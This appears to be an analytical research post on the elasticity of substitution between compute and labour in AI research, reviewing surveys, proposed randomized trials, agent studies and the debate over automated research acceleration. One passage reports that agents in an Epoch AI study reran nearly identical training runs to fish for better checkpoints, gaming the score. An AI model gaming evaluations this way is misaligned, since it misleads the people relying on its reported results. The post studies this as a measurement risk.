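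The result could also depend on how respondents combine percentages. Suppose a manager expects a 20% gain from doubling researchers and a 30% gain from doubling compute, and adds them to get 50% for both. The product of 1.2 and 1.3 is 1.56, which is more than 1.5. The test would therefore indicate that compute and labour are substitutes, with a σ of 2.4, even though the manager may have no opinion about substitution. It would be safer to ask how much doubling compute would add for a team that had already doubled in size, and compare that with the answer for the current team.

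The survey wouldn't measure β, so r would still have to come from growth rates. The survey would also need to specify a period, because a manager thinking about the next five years would allow more for ideas getting harder to find than one thinking about the next month. No lab seems to have published answers to the three questions.

### What researchers have said

The closest substitute is Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), which reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine 30 AI copies of each person at their company, each thinking 30 times as fast as a human, while compute for experiments and training kept growing at its recent rate. The researchers guessed that AI progress would be 2 to 20 times as fast.

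Labour rises 900-fold in this scenario, so in the Cobb–Douglas case their answers imply a λ(1 − ε_K) between 0.10 and 0.44. Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, which supports their AI 2027 scenario, put the average answer at about 5. They doubled it to 10 to get the speedup in algorithms alone, because about half of AI progress comes from training compute. A tenfold speedup implies a λ(1 − ε_K) of 0.34, which is about what ε_K = 2/3 would give if λ were 1.

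These guesses don't fit with strong complementarity. If ε_K were two thirds and σ were 0.5, even unlimited labour could speed up algorithmic progress by at most a factor of 1.5. Yet most interviewees named the running time of experiments as the main constraint. One said that a backlog of experiments was already waiting for compute. Others pointed out that small experiments are limited mainly by the time it takes to code them, so cheap labour would allow many more. Some methods don't work at small scale, though. One example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, which works for GPT-3 but might do nothing for GPT-2.

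The researchers disagreed most about whether more thought would lead to better experiments. One believed that people already choose experiments well, and that noise in the results limits how much better anyone could choose. Another suspected that a few experiments are worth far more than the rest, and that abundant labour would find more of them. The interviewers also asked about separate sources of speedup, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments. According to Kokotajlo and Lifland, multiplying those answers together gives an average speedup of 14 times, almost three times what the same people said when asked directly.

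### Where the compute exponent of 0.43 comes from

Kokotajlo and Lifland also used two informal polls about compute. In a Twitter poll with 185 responses, the median answer was that ten times the compute would make the respondent's own research 1.2 to 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered a similar poll on Slack. Their median answers were 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute and 0.6 times as fast with a tenth of it.

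Kokotajlo and Lifland thought that research at the leading labs depends more on compute than these people's work does, so they lowered the 0.6 to 0.4. They then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and estimated that research would run at 22% of its original speed. Researchers who think 30 times as fast have a thirtieth of the compute per hour of thinking, so they would make progress about 7 times as fast (30 × 0.22). That corresponds to a compute exponent (λε_K) of about 0.43.

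The exponent of 0.43 is only partly a survey result. The Slack researchers' answer about a tenth of the compute implies an exponent of 0.22, and their answer about ten times the compute implies 0.07. The forecasters adjusted the figure upward, which may well be right, but the adjustment didn't come from anyone at a leading lab.

Kokotajlo and Lifland guessed that 30 times as many researchers, on top of the faster thinking, would speed up progress by a further factor of 3, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6. This implies a labour exponent of 0.32. Together, the two exponents give a λ of 0.75 and an ε_K of 0.57. This ε_K is not far from the two thirds that Ho and Whitfill took from OpenAI's budget.

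One commenter in an online discussion estimated that a lab with the same researchers but a fifth of the compute would make algorithmic progress about half as fast. This also implies an exponent of 0.43, but the commenter had compared the estimate with the AI 2027 numbers, so it isn't independent support. The commenter expected the same cut in compute to make progress 3.5 times slower if AI did all the research, because the lab would then lose researchers as well as experiments.

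The Slack answers hint that σ is below 1, though Kokotajlo and Lifland didn't use them this way. If σ were 1, anyone who expected a tenth of the compute to reduce speed to 0.6 of its current level should expect ten times the compute to multiply speed by 1.67. The median answer was 1.18. A σ below 1 would fit these answers better, because compute would then matter more when it is scarce than when it is plentiful. However, six people's medians are very weak evidence, and the respondents may have had no plans for using ten times the compute.

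### Faster work and faster progress

Kokotajlo and Lifland also asked eight friends who had worked at OpenAI or Google DeepMind how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there, rather than the median. The median answer was 6.25 times. If ε_K is two thirds and λ is 1, the best researcher would have to do the work of about 240 median ones to produce such a gain. The respondents may have exaggerated, or better researchers may also get more out of the lab's compute, an effect left out of models that treat talent only as extra labour. The respondents attributed a factor of 3.25 to better choice of experiments, and a researcher who gets the same answer from a third of the experiments has in effect tripled the lab's compute.

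People answering these questions can easily confuse faster work with faster progress. An engineer who writes code in half the time may still have to wait overnight for the same training run. A late-2024 survey asked four frontier AI researchers how much AI was speeding up algorithmic progress, and at least two seemed to misunderstand this difference. Survey respondents, like managers, also have little experience of large changes in one input alone.

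Surveys from 2026 have larger samples but ask about AI tools instead. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, including 71 researchers, and asked how much more value they created with AI. METR preferred value to speed because AI changes which tasks people do. For example, a researcher might use AI to build a data dashboard that they would never have made by hand, which appears to save days of work but may add little value. METR also describes a survey in Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos Preview, in which 4 of 18 respondents thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after three months of work on its scaffolding. Neither survey asked what respondents would do with more compute.

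Forecasting surveys have a different problem, because people can give the same answer for different reasons. METR (2025) ran a pilot survey that asked 8 experts and 10 superforecasters, people with a strong record of prediction, whether AI progress would become more than three times as fast. Cunningham and colleagues quote the median chances of a threefold acceleration by 2029 as 20% for the experts and 8% for the superforecasters. Someone could give a low probability because they expect AI to remain a poor researcher, or because they expect good AI researchers to run out of compute.

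### Randomizing labour and compute

Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much they innovate. The simplest way to randomise labour as well is a two-by-two grid, with team size (small or large) and compute budget (small or large) assigned independently at random. All teams start from the same model and code and work for the same number of weeks.

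To measure progress, the lab would use each team's final method to train a model to a fixed level of performance. The team's gain in ln A is the reduction in the natural log of the training compute required. The lab should keep these runs out of the teams' budgets and repeat them to average out luck. It should also repeat some at a much larger scale than any team's budget allows, to see which gains still hold.

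Comparing small and large budgets gives the effect of compute, and comparing small and large teams gives the effect of labour. The curvature that identifies σ is how much more compute helps large teams than small ones, which is a difference between two differences. Subtracting one noisy difference from another doubles the standard error, so the experiment needs four times as many teams for the same precision. It needs still more if the curvature is smaller than the effects of compute and labour, as it usually is.

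The table shows how many teams a lab would need for an 80% chance of detecting each effect at the 5% significance level. I again assume that λ is 0.5 and ε_K is two thirds, and that differences in luck and talent cause about a third of teams to achieve less than 0.6 times or more than 1.65 times the typical result.

| What the lab wants to detect | Inputs differ twofold | Inputs differ tenfold |
|---|---|---|
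| An effect of compute, if σ is 1 | 150 teams | 13 teams |
| An effect of labour, if σ is 1 | 590 | 53 |
| That σ is not 1, if it is 0.5 | 11,300 | 120 |
| That σ is not 1, if it is 2 | 44,300 | 390 |

A trial with twofold differences could measure ε_K but could not realistically measure σ. A trial with tenfold differences would need about one-eleventh as many teams to measure the main effects and about one-hundredth as many to measure σ.

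A three-by-three grid would be better still, because a two-by-two grid relies on λ being constant. If very large teams duplicate more of one another's work, the gain from increasing both inputs will be smaller than expected, and compute and labour will look like substitutes when they aren't. In a larger grid, some teams have both inputs scaled up by the same factor. Their research effort grows by that factor whatever σ is, so their results show whether λ changes with size.

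### Why a lab might not run it

The obvious obstacle is cost. If small teams have 2 researchers and large ones have 20, 120 teams need about 1,300 people. Six weeks of their time at $150 an hour would cost about $47 million, before any compute. The lab would also lose the work those people would otherwise have done.

Six weeks may also be too short. A team that suddenly gets ten times the compute will at first run bigger versions of the experiments it had already planned. Given a year, it might choose different research questions, and a team with plenty of people and few chips might learn to get by on smaller runs. A short trial would therefore tend to underestimate σ. It would also miss ideas that take longer than six weeks to work out.

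Ho and Whitfill doubt that experiments will settle the question, partly because testing a method at the scale of the largest models takes as much compute as training one, so few organizations could do it. A trial on small models might show that compute hardly matters, but only because small models don't need much, as in the nanoGPT contest.

Researchers in the same company also talk to each other. If a team with a large compute budget finds a good trick and shares it, the other teams' results improve too, and the measured effect of compute shrinks. Separating the teams would solve this, but sharing ideas is part of what makes labs productive. Giving the teams unrelated problems would help, but it would make their results harder to compare.

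### Using AI agents as the labour

Using AI agents would make the experiment much cheaper. Each run would have one budget for the agents' thinking and another for their experiments. If each budget is either $300 or $3,000, the average run costs $3,300, and 120 runs cost about $400,000, less than 1% of the wage bill for human researchers. An experimenter can also start hundreds of copies of an agent from the same point and stop them from sharing ideas, which is harder to do with people.

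The allowances for compute and researchers have to be separate. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) makes the same point about research agents in general, on the grounds that model calls, chip time and expert attention aren't interchangeable. It also recommends fixing the budget levels and stopping rules in advance, using the same tasks at every budget level, and hiding the budgets from whoever judges the results.

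No published study seems to have randomly varied agents' thinking and their experiment compute separately. Most studies increase both together. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research agent from Meta that runs up to eight workers at once on machine learning competitions. Each worker has its own chip, so eight workers complete about eight times as many experiments as one. On average, the agent ranked above 81.5% of human entrants after 24 hours and above 83.1% after 72 hours. Tripling the time tripled both thinking and experiment compute, so the small gain reflects the return to both combined, on a scale where improvement gets harder near the top.

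*Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026) has the same difficulty, although it covers more than 8,000 agent runs and teams of up to 100 agents. On one task, a team of 100 needed 100 H100 chips to judge its attempts and 40 more powerful chips to run the agents, all for 12 hours. Because of the expense, the study ran its large teams on only four tasks, with one to five runs per team size. That is too little data to estimate curvature, and the study also didn't vary the two inputs separately.

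*AutoScientists* (2026) comes closer. It compared a self-organizing team of agents with a single agent at improving a small language model, where every experiment was a five-minute training run on one H100. The team reached a given loss after 34 experiments and the single agent after 65, so more thought per experiment had replaced almost half of the experiments. With a σ of 1 and an ε_K of two thirds, we would expect that saving if the team did about 3.7 times as much thinking. A second comparison, with a different ratio of thinking to experiments, could start to show the curvature. But the team also worked differently from the single agent. In another test, the team's first successful idea was one that the single agent never proposed in 100 attempts, so the team's advantage may have come from variety more than from the amount of thinking.

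The experimenter should decide how much compute each run gets, rather than leaving it to the agent. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that coding agents that used more of their computing budget scored higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 over 312 runs, even when the agent and the model stayed the same. This may be endogeneity again, since an agent may keep going because its search is going well.

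*RSIGym* (2026) provides an environment that charges an agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops all paid work when the agent has used up a budget that experimenters can set. Experimenters could measure the returns to resources in general by varying this budget. With a small change, the environment could be much more useful for estimating σ. It would also charge the agent for its own thinking, and randomly vary the price of training runs relative to thinking. Experimenters could then get an estimate like Whitfill and Wu's from how agents divided their budgets at different prices, without the problem of prices that follow a trend. This would require agents that spend their money sensibly.

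### What weak agents can't tell us

Current agents often don't make good use of extra time. *ResearchGym* (2026) found that agents' progress on research tasks usually levelled off after about nine hours. After that, they spent much of their budget on retries, debugging and repeats of similar experiments, probably because they lost track of what they had done. In a randomized trial, this would look like strongly diminishing returns to labour, and an analyst might wrongly conclude that research needs more compute rather than agents with better memories. The result could also depend on how the experimenter adds labour. *From Search to Research* (2026) notes that RE-Bench, a benchmark for research agents, varied both the length of attempts and the number of independent attempts. Fresh attempts would avoid the memory problem, but they can't build on one another.

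Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) is the most direct test of whether agents can replace researchers. Owen and Bye gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 GPU-hours each and asked them to invent a method for the later stages of training. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. It was published too late for either agent to have seen it. After an adjustment for slower training, Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Two newer models that had probably seen the human paper in training still didn't match its result.

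This is good evidence that those agents couldn't do what the human researchers had done with a few thousand dollars of compute. It isn't evidence about ε_K or σ, because both agents had the same compute budget and the study didn't vary the number of agents. Ten times the GPU-hours might have produced a success or just more failed experiments. The study also tested only one invention. Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than models from a year ago would have.

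Their study did show a risk for any trial that randomizes compute. Both agents repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described some of its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". An agent with ten times the compute can do ten times as many reruns, so compute would appear to produce progress even if no agent had learned anything. Hambardzumyan and colleagues guard against this by hiding the test answers from the agents and choosing the final entry with data not used in the search. A trial of compute and labour would need the same protections.

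Even a well-run trial would measure σ only for the agents that took part. An agent with poor judgment can't use extra thinking to avoid a wasted experiment, so it depends on compute more than a good researcher would. If better models are better at planning experiments, σ will be higher for them. A lab would have to repeat the trial with each new generation of models to find out whether σ had risen.

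## Applying the estimates to research with far more labour and the same compute

The estimates come from years when labs added compute faster than they added people. Compute per researcher rises by about 57% a year at the growth rates in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. If AI systems take over the research while the stock of chips stays fixed, compute per researcher will fall, perhaps by a factor of 1,000. A formula that fits the existing data very well can still be badly wrong about research under those conditions.

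Take a lab with an ε_K of 0.67 and set its research effort to 1. If its labour rises by a factor of n and its experiment compute stays the same, the CES function gives

F = [ε_K + (1 − ε_K) · n^s]^(1/s), where s = (σ − 1)/σ

The table compares a 1,000-fold rise in labour with the past three years. At the same growth rates, compute would have grown 49-fold and labour 13-fold over those years. The σ of 0.7 is an estimate for capital and labour in American manufacturing, and the σ of 2.58 is Whitfill and Wu's estimate from wages and chip prices.

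| σ | Growth of research effort over the past three years | Growth with 1,000 times the labour and the same compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 34-fold | 2.4-fold |
| 1 | 32-fold | 10-fold |
| 2.58 | 28-fold | 170-fold |

The three versions of the past are nearly the same, but their forecasts differ by a factor of 70. Each can match a threefold yearly growth of A with a suitable r between 0.93 and 0.99, and nobody measures A well enough to tell which version is right.

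If λ is 0.5, to allow for duplicated work, the growth rate of A is multiplied by only the square root of the figure in the last column. A lab that had been tripling its efficiency every year would at first improve it 5.5-fold a year with a σ of 0.7, 31-fold with a σ of 1, and more than a million-fold with a σ of 2.58. It couldn't keep up that last rate for long if ideas get harder to find.

The law of motion also comes from a very different setting. Ho and Whitfill point out that Jones wrote it for a whole economy, where the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year.

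### The ceiling when σ is below 1

When σ is below 1, s is negative, so n^s shrinks towards zero as labour grows. Only the compute term is left, and research effort can never exceed

ε_K^(−σ/(1−σ))

times its starting level. With an ε_K of 0.67, the ceilings are:

| σ | Effort with 1,000 times the labour | Ceiling with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.61 | 1.85 | 1.9 |
| 0.7 | 2.4 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 5.8 | 37 |

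At a σ of 0.7, a 1,000-fold increase in labour gets the lab 94% of the maximum gain possible from adding labour. At a σ of 0.9, getting half of the maximum gain would take about 13 million times the labour, so the limit hardly matters. A σ slightly below 1 therefore has very different consequences from a σ of 0.7, although both make compute and labour complements.

The ceiling also depends on ε_K, which is estimated from compute's share of research spending. For a σ of 0.7, the ceiling is 4.0 if ε_K is 0.55 and 1.6 if it is 0.82. Both values are consistent with companies' accounts.

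### The debate over compute bottlenecks

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* uses Oberfield and Raval's elasticity of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that AI research can't accelerate for long on a fixed stock of chips. If researchers were the only input, it says, such an acceleration would be about as likely as not. But researchers also need data from experiments, and in industry it is often hard to replace one input with another. According to Epoch AI, an elasticity that low would end the acceleration before efficiency had improved tenfold.

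Epoch AI doesn't show the calculation, but a simple one gives a similar answer. Suppose compute and labour start out equally important, r is 3, and AI labour grows in proportion to A. Acceleration continues while the labour elasticity is above 1/r, or one third. With a σ of 0.7, this elasticity falls to one third once labour has grown fivefold, so acceleration ends when efficiency is five times its starting level. If r is 2 or less, acceleration never begins.

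As further evidence, Epoch AI notes that among the kinds of software it has studied, AI has had both the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each 3- to 4-fold a year. It concedes that this doesn't show how poorly compute and labour substitute for each other. It also notes that programming libraries and AI coding tools have automated much of researchers' work without dramatically accelerating progress. But that is evidence about how well one research task can replace another, and a lab could see the same result with any σ between compute and labour.

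Epoch AI's strongest argument is probably about the burden of proof. Nobody has seen a field advance by many orders of magnitude through extra thought alone, and economists have at least measured substitution in manufacturing. But Epoch AI says it knows of no good estimate of σ for AI research and can't rule out a value of 1 or more.

Tom Davidson of Forethought replied that the manufacturing estimate is a weak guide. In the data behind such estimates, the ratio of labour to capital typically varies only about twofold, and economists have never tested the CES function over the range that automated research would cover. A washing machine factory also has no equivalent of the smaller or shorter experiments that can save an AI lab compute. AI researchers can look for improvements that need little testing too, such as better tools around a finished model. Davidson adds that only one of these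 approaches has to work.

The manufacturing estimates also describe the effect of adding workers to a factory, whereas automated researchers may be more capable than today's. This is Davidson's most important point, because more capable researchers can raise the ceiling by choosing better experiments. If better choices have the same effect as tripling the lab's compute, the ceiling at a σ of 0.7 rises from 2.5 to 7.6.

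Davidson also infers σ from the ceiling on how much extra labour can speed up progress. He thinks that unlimited, superintelligent labour would surely speed it up at least tenfold, and probably thirtyfold, so σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. His inference assumes that compute and labour matter equally today. With a σ of 0.83, this gives a ceiling of 32, but an ε_K of 0.67 lowers the ceiling to 7.4, which is below his tenfold minimum. Keeping that minimum with the same ε_K requires a σ of at least 0.85. The minimum comes from his own reasoning and conversations with AI researchers, so it is also a judgment about how well labour can substitute for compute, expressed as a speed-up instead of a value of σ.

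*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* tries to support such judgments by imagining a company with a real lab's compute but fewer, weaker and much slower researchers. Most people would expect it to progress far more slowly than the real lab. The essay uses this to question the view that a similar improvement in labour, starting from the real lab, would achieve little. Its automated company has 200,000 copies of the best human researcher, each thinking 50 times as fast, and its best guess is that progress would be about 20 times as fast. With an ε_K of 0.67, that speed-up requires σ to be above 0.88, even if λ is 1.

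The comparison is fair only if real labs aren't near the point where extra labour stops helping. A company with hardly any researchers would be short of labour at any σ, so its slow progress is weak evidence of what happens when labour is abundant.

The history of AI research is a harder test of a low σ. A commenter on Davidson's essay estimated that compute for AI experiments had grown by about eight orders of magnitude in 13 years, and labour by three or four. If σ is 0.7 and ε_K is 0.67 today, a lab with a ten-thousandth of today's compute per researcher would have had an ε_K of 0.99, and doubling its researchers would have raised research effort by less than 1%. The lab would also have spent nearly all its money on compute, and that share would have fallen as chips got cheaper. In Whitfill and Wu's data, however, labs' spending on compute grew faster than their spending on wages.

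This is good evidence against a σ of 0.7 if compute is measured in arithmetic operations, but much weaker evidence if the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, because the number of those hasn't grown by orders of magnitude.

Much therefore depends on whether the important improvements carry over from small models to large ones, which Josephson calls a key crux. A lab could test this by finding a set of improvements using only small runs and then trying them in a frontier model. Davidson's case would be much stronger if they worked just as well there, and Epoch AI's would be if most of the gains shrank or disappeared. The nanoGPT contest can't settle this because its model is so small. METR adds that pretraining is only one part of AI research, and that nobody knows how a speedup there would combine with the rest.

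The two sides' conclusions are closer than their arguments suggest. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, AI companies could gain five orders of magnitude of effective training compute within a year without more hardware. Epoch AI's essay calls a software-only acceleration unlikely by default. In February 2026, another Epoch AI article called the bottleneck argument suggestive but its evidence shaky, and said that automated researchers might plausibly overcome the bottleneck.

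### If σ changes along the way

The discussion so far has treated σ as fixed, but Davidson cites a hypothesis by Charles Jones that it is low in the short run and higher in the long run. For example, a factory that suddenly gets twice the workers has too few machines for them, but over the years its managers can adopt production methods that need fewer machines per worker. Being able to change methods allows a lot of substitution between workers and machines, even if each method allows little.

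For the lab in the first table, this could mean a 2.4-fold gain at first, when σ is 0.7, and a tenfold gain once the lab has reorganized its research and σ has risen to 1. Human organizations might take years to reorganize. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could do it in days or weeks, in which case the short-run σ would hardly matter.

Compute may limit how quickly research can reorganize around smaller experiments. Researchers have to check that small runs predict the results of large ones, and those checks require large runs.

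σ could fall as well. Suppose that up to 30 times today's labour can replace experiments as the Cobb–Douglas formula predicts, and that beyond this point there are no more useful savings to find. A lab that tried ten times the labour would measure a σ of 1 and forecast a tenfold gain from 1,000 times the labour. The actual gain would be 3.1-fold. Even a perfect randomized trial can't rule this out beyond the range of labour it covers.

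There may also be a limit that doesn't depend on σ. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that a field can use only so much research effort at once. No number of new engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because improvements take several rounds of design and testing. In AI research, some computations have to wait for the results of others, so more chips allow more experiments at once but don't shorten this sequence. Researchers also need to divide up the work and learn from each other's results.

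In the notation used here, λ would fall towards zero as research effort grew, even if compute and labour grew together. Trammell thinks better tools, such as software for coordinating teams of agents, have historically raised the limit fast enough that it hasn't mattered much. If so, we can learn little about the limit from past growth rates. Automated research would keep accelerating only if the limit also rose fast enough.

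A fixed-compute test is harder to interpret because if 1,000 copies of an agent achieve little more than ten, they may be short of experiments or they may be getting in each other's way. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same problem for a fixed period, then seeing whether better coordination tools let more of them work usefully.

### Tadepalli's model

Tadepalli (October 2026) built a model of automated research that includes inference compute but leaves out experiment compute, which avoids the compute bottleneck. The model's σ measures how easily work on one research task can make up for a lack of work on another, so it limits how far AI labour can replace human labour on the tasks AI can't yet do. Tadepalli notes that no estimate of this σ exists. He uses 0.61, from an economic model of AI automation called GATE, with a range from 0 to 0.83.

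In this model, acceleration sustains itself only if two returns are both above 1. The efficiency return is the growth rate of AI's efficiency at fixed tasks divided by the growth rate of research labour, or 0.92/0.86 = 1.07. The capability return measures whether AI is taking over the remaining human tasks fast enough. Tadepalli estimates that better software shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do at a rate of about 1.16 a year, which gives

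capability return = 1.16 / ((1 − σ) · 0.86)

or about 3.5 at a σ of 0.61. He then drew all the inputs at random from their ranges 200,000 times. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the draws.

Learning the true σ would remove 2% of the uncertainty about whether acceleration sustains itself, while learning the growth of efficiency would remove 45%. σ matters less because it appears only in the capability return, which is the lower of the two returns in 20% of draws. With the other inputs at their central values, the capability return is 1.35 if σ is 0 and 7.9 if σ is 0.83, so no value of σ in Tadepalli's range would change whether acceleration sustains itself.

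The 2% concerns substitution among research tasks and doesn't show that the split between compute and labour hardly matters. The model contains no ε_K and no elasticity between experiments and labour, so none of the uncertainty in its results can be traced to them. Tadepalli says this, and calls experiment compute one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

By a rough calculation, the chance of self-sustaining acceleration could depend heavily on how easily labour can replace experiments. Suppose research effort combines experiment compute with Tadepalli's research labour in Cobb–Douglas form, with an ε_K of 0.67, and the rest of his calibration stays the same. If experiment compute is fixed, both returns shrink to a third of their value, so the lower one has to start above 3 for acceleration to sustain itself. In Tadepalli's simulation, it exceeds 2.21 in only 2.5% of draws, so the share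 of draws with self-sustaining acceleration would fall from 49% to less than 2.5%. If labour could easily replace experiments, with an elasticity of substitution above 1, the share would stay at 49%.

Tadepalli allows for experiment compute only in the top of his range for the growth of research inputs, 1.15 a year, which is Ho and Whitfill's figure for compute and labour combined. Using this figure corrects for the help that growing compute gave past researchers, but not for the loss of that help once compute stops growing.

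### Measuring local elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues don't choose a formula for research effort, arguing that nobody understands well enough how human researchers, AI systems and experiments combine. To tell whether progress is now accelerating by itself, one only needs to know how much research effort rises when AI gets slightly more capable, with chips and human staff held fixed. A lab could in principle measure this without knowing σ. If compute is already a bottleneck, the measured effect will be small.

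However, the answer holds only for the present mix of inputs. Suppose a lab correctly measures a labour elasticity of 0.33 today. After a tenfold increase in labour with the same compute, the elasticity would be 0.16 if σ is 0.7, still 0.33 if σ is 1, and 0.67 if σ is 2.58. Cunningham and colleagues say that their elasticities may change, and that σ controls how quickly the benefit of better AI falls as experiments become the bottleneck.

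They also describe "growth spurts", in which AI speeds up only part of the work. Suppose training consists of two processes that use equal amounts of compute. If AI makes one of them ten times as efficient, total compute falls by 45%, and however much that process improves, the total saving can never exceed 50%. Acceleration measured early in such a spurt could appear self-sustaining even though it would soon end.

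Cunningham and colleagues use the split between compute and labour when they estimate the effect of better AI from spending. They set this effect equal to γ, the value of a more capable model relative to more agents, multiplied by inference's share of research spending. Self-sustaining acceleration requires this product to exceed 0.15. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3, so even at the top of that range, inference would have to take more than half of research spending. If experiments keep two thirds of the budget, γ would have to exceed 0.45. This calculation leaves out the gain from running agents more cheaply, which they treat as a separate feedback loop and think is currently weak.

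Labs could deal with changing elasticities by measuring them repeatedly. They would need to do so more often the faster the mix of inputs changes, and the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding agents grew a hundredfold in only six months.
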